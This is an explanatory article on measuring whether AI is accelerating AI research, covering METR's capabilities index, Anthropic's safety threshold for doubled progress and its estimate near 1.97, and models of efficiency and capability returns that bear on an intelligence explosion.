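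AECI consists largely of well-specified tasks, ones with clearly stated criteria for success, because benchmarks can score them. Choosing a problem worth solving and deciding that a project has failed are not such tasks, and the AI agents that tried to write NeurIPS papers did both badly. METR lists the index's focus on verifiable tasks among the reasons the acceleration might be overstated, and says it is less certain how far the finding extends to broader, less clearly defined work. But it also notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

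Ball suspects that people usually do the specifying. He calls it "weak recursion" when a technology helps to produce better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make more and better iron, and "strong recursion" when a technology plans and builds its successor on its own. He considers the study good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion.

The distinction is useful, but it does not settle whether an explosion is possible. People can set the goals while AI does a growing share of the work, and progress will still accelerate if each improvement speeds up the next enough. Relying on people to specify tasks is more likely to limit how short each round can be than to prevent this acceleration.

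### A safety threshold at twice the speed

The measurement matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra, meeting it requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase plausibly be due to AI.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, but one below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and saying that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models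 of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

A few days before METR's report appeared, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. In the new version, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

The evidence can't settle this, because the 95% interval for a later estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The comparison period matters too, because the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, and METR warns that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. A company could choose to act when the estimate reaches 1.5, or when there is a one-in-four chance that the true figure exceeds 2. Either rule would trigger precautions before anyone was sure,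 and the company would have less to gain from disputing small differences in the estimate.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could double the pace of research and still gradually slow down if the company stopped adding people and chips. To estimate whether it would, researchers need a model of how AI progress feeds back into research, and the data they look for depends on the model they use.

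Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He bases part of his doubt on OpenAI's records of real research tasks. The company's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes. A conversion from the Capabilities Index predicts a horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times as long.

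The gap suggests that benchmarks are a poor guide to how long AI can do research unaided. It does not show that they exaggerate by a factor of 16, because, as Naam admits, the two sets of tasks differ. A loop in which people step in every 15 minutes can still accelerate if those people work much faster than before. Naam calls for better data, and records like OpenAI's from other companies, using the same definition of success, would be an obvious start.

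*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* considers a company whose computing and human staff stay fixed, and calculates a return for each of two kinds of progress. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. The capability return is the number of times the limit that human-only tasks place on research doubles for the same increase in research. Progress accelerates if both returns are above 1, but growth eventually slows if either is below 1.

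The paper's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so both conditions hold, though the second only barely. The 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. In the model's long run, each doubling of total research raises the growth rate by only 5% if the efficiency return is 1.07. If the return is 0.45, each doubling cuts the growth rate by about a third, and if it is 2.52, each doubling nearly triples it. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulated cases.

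The largest source of this uncertainty is the rate at which efficiency is improving, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress leads to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for knowing everything else in the model.

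The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons, so it can't be extended to the newest models until someone can measure their horizons. The paper combines the growth in time horizons with an assumption about how many research tasks are very long. If, for instance, half as many tasks took more than 32 hours as took more than 16, doubling the horizon from 16 to 32 hours would halve the share of tasks left to people. The paper's model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments and training, which might stop an explosion even if both returns were high.

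Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2026) also separate capability from efficiency. According to *Efficiency vs Capability*, they focus on directly measuring how much one quantity responds to another, rather than deriving the response from a detailed model of research tasks. This requires fewer assumptions but makes less use of historical data. Companies would therefore have to provide the missing measurements. For example, they could record how much more a research team achieves when it gets a better model but no extra chips.

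Some of the missing data may already exist. The material Anthropic showed METR included historical figures on algorithmic efficiency, the efficiency of running its models, and the computing its AI agents used over time. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of these data, so outsiders have only a summary of what they covered.
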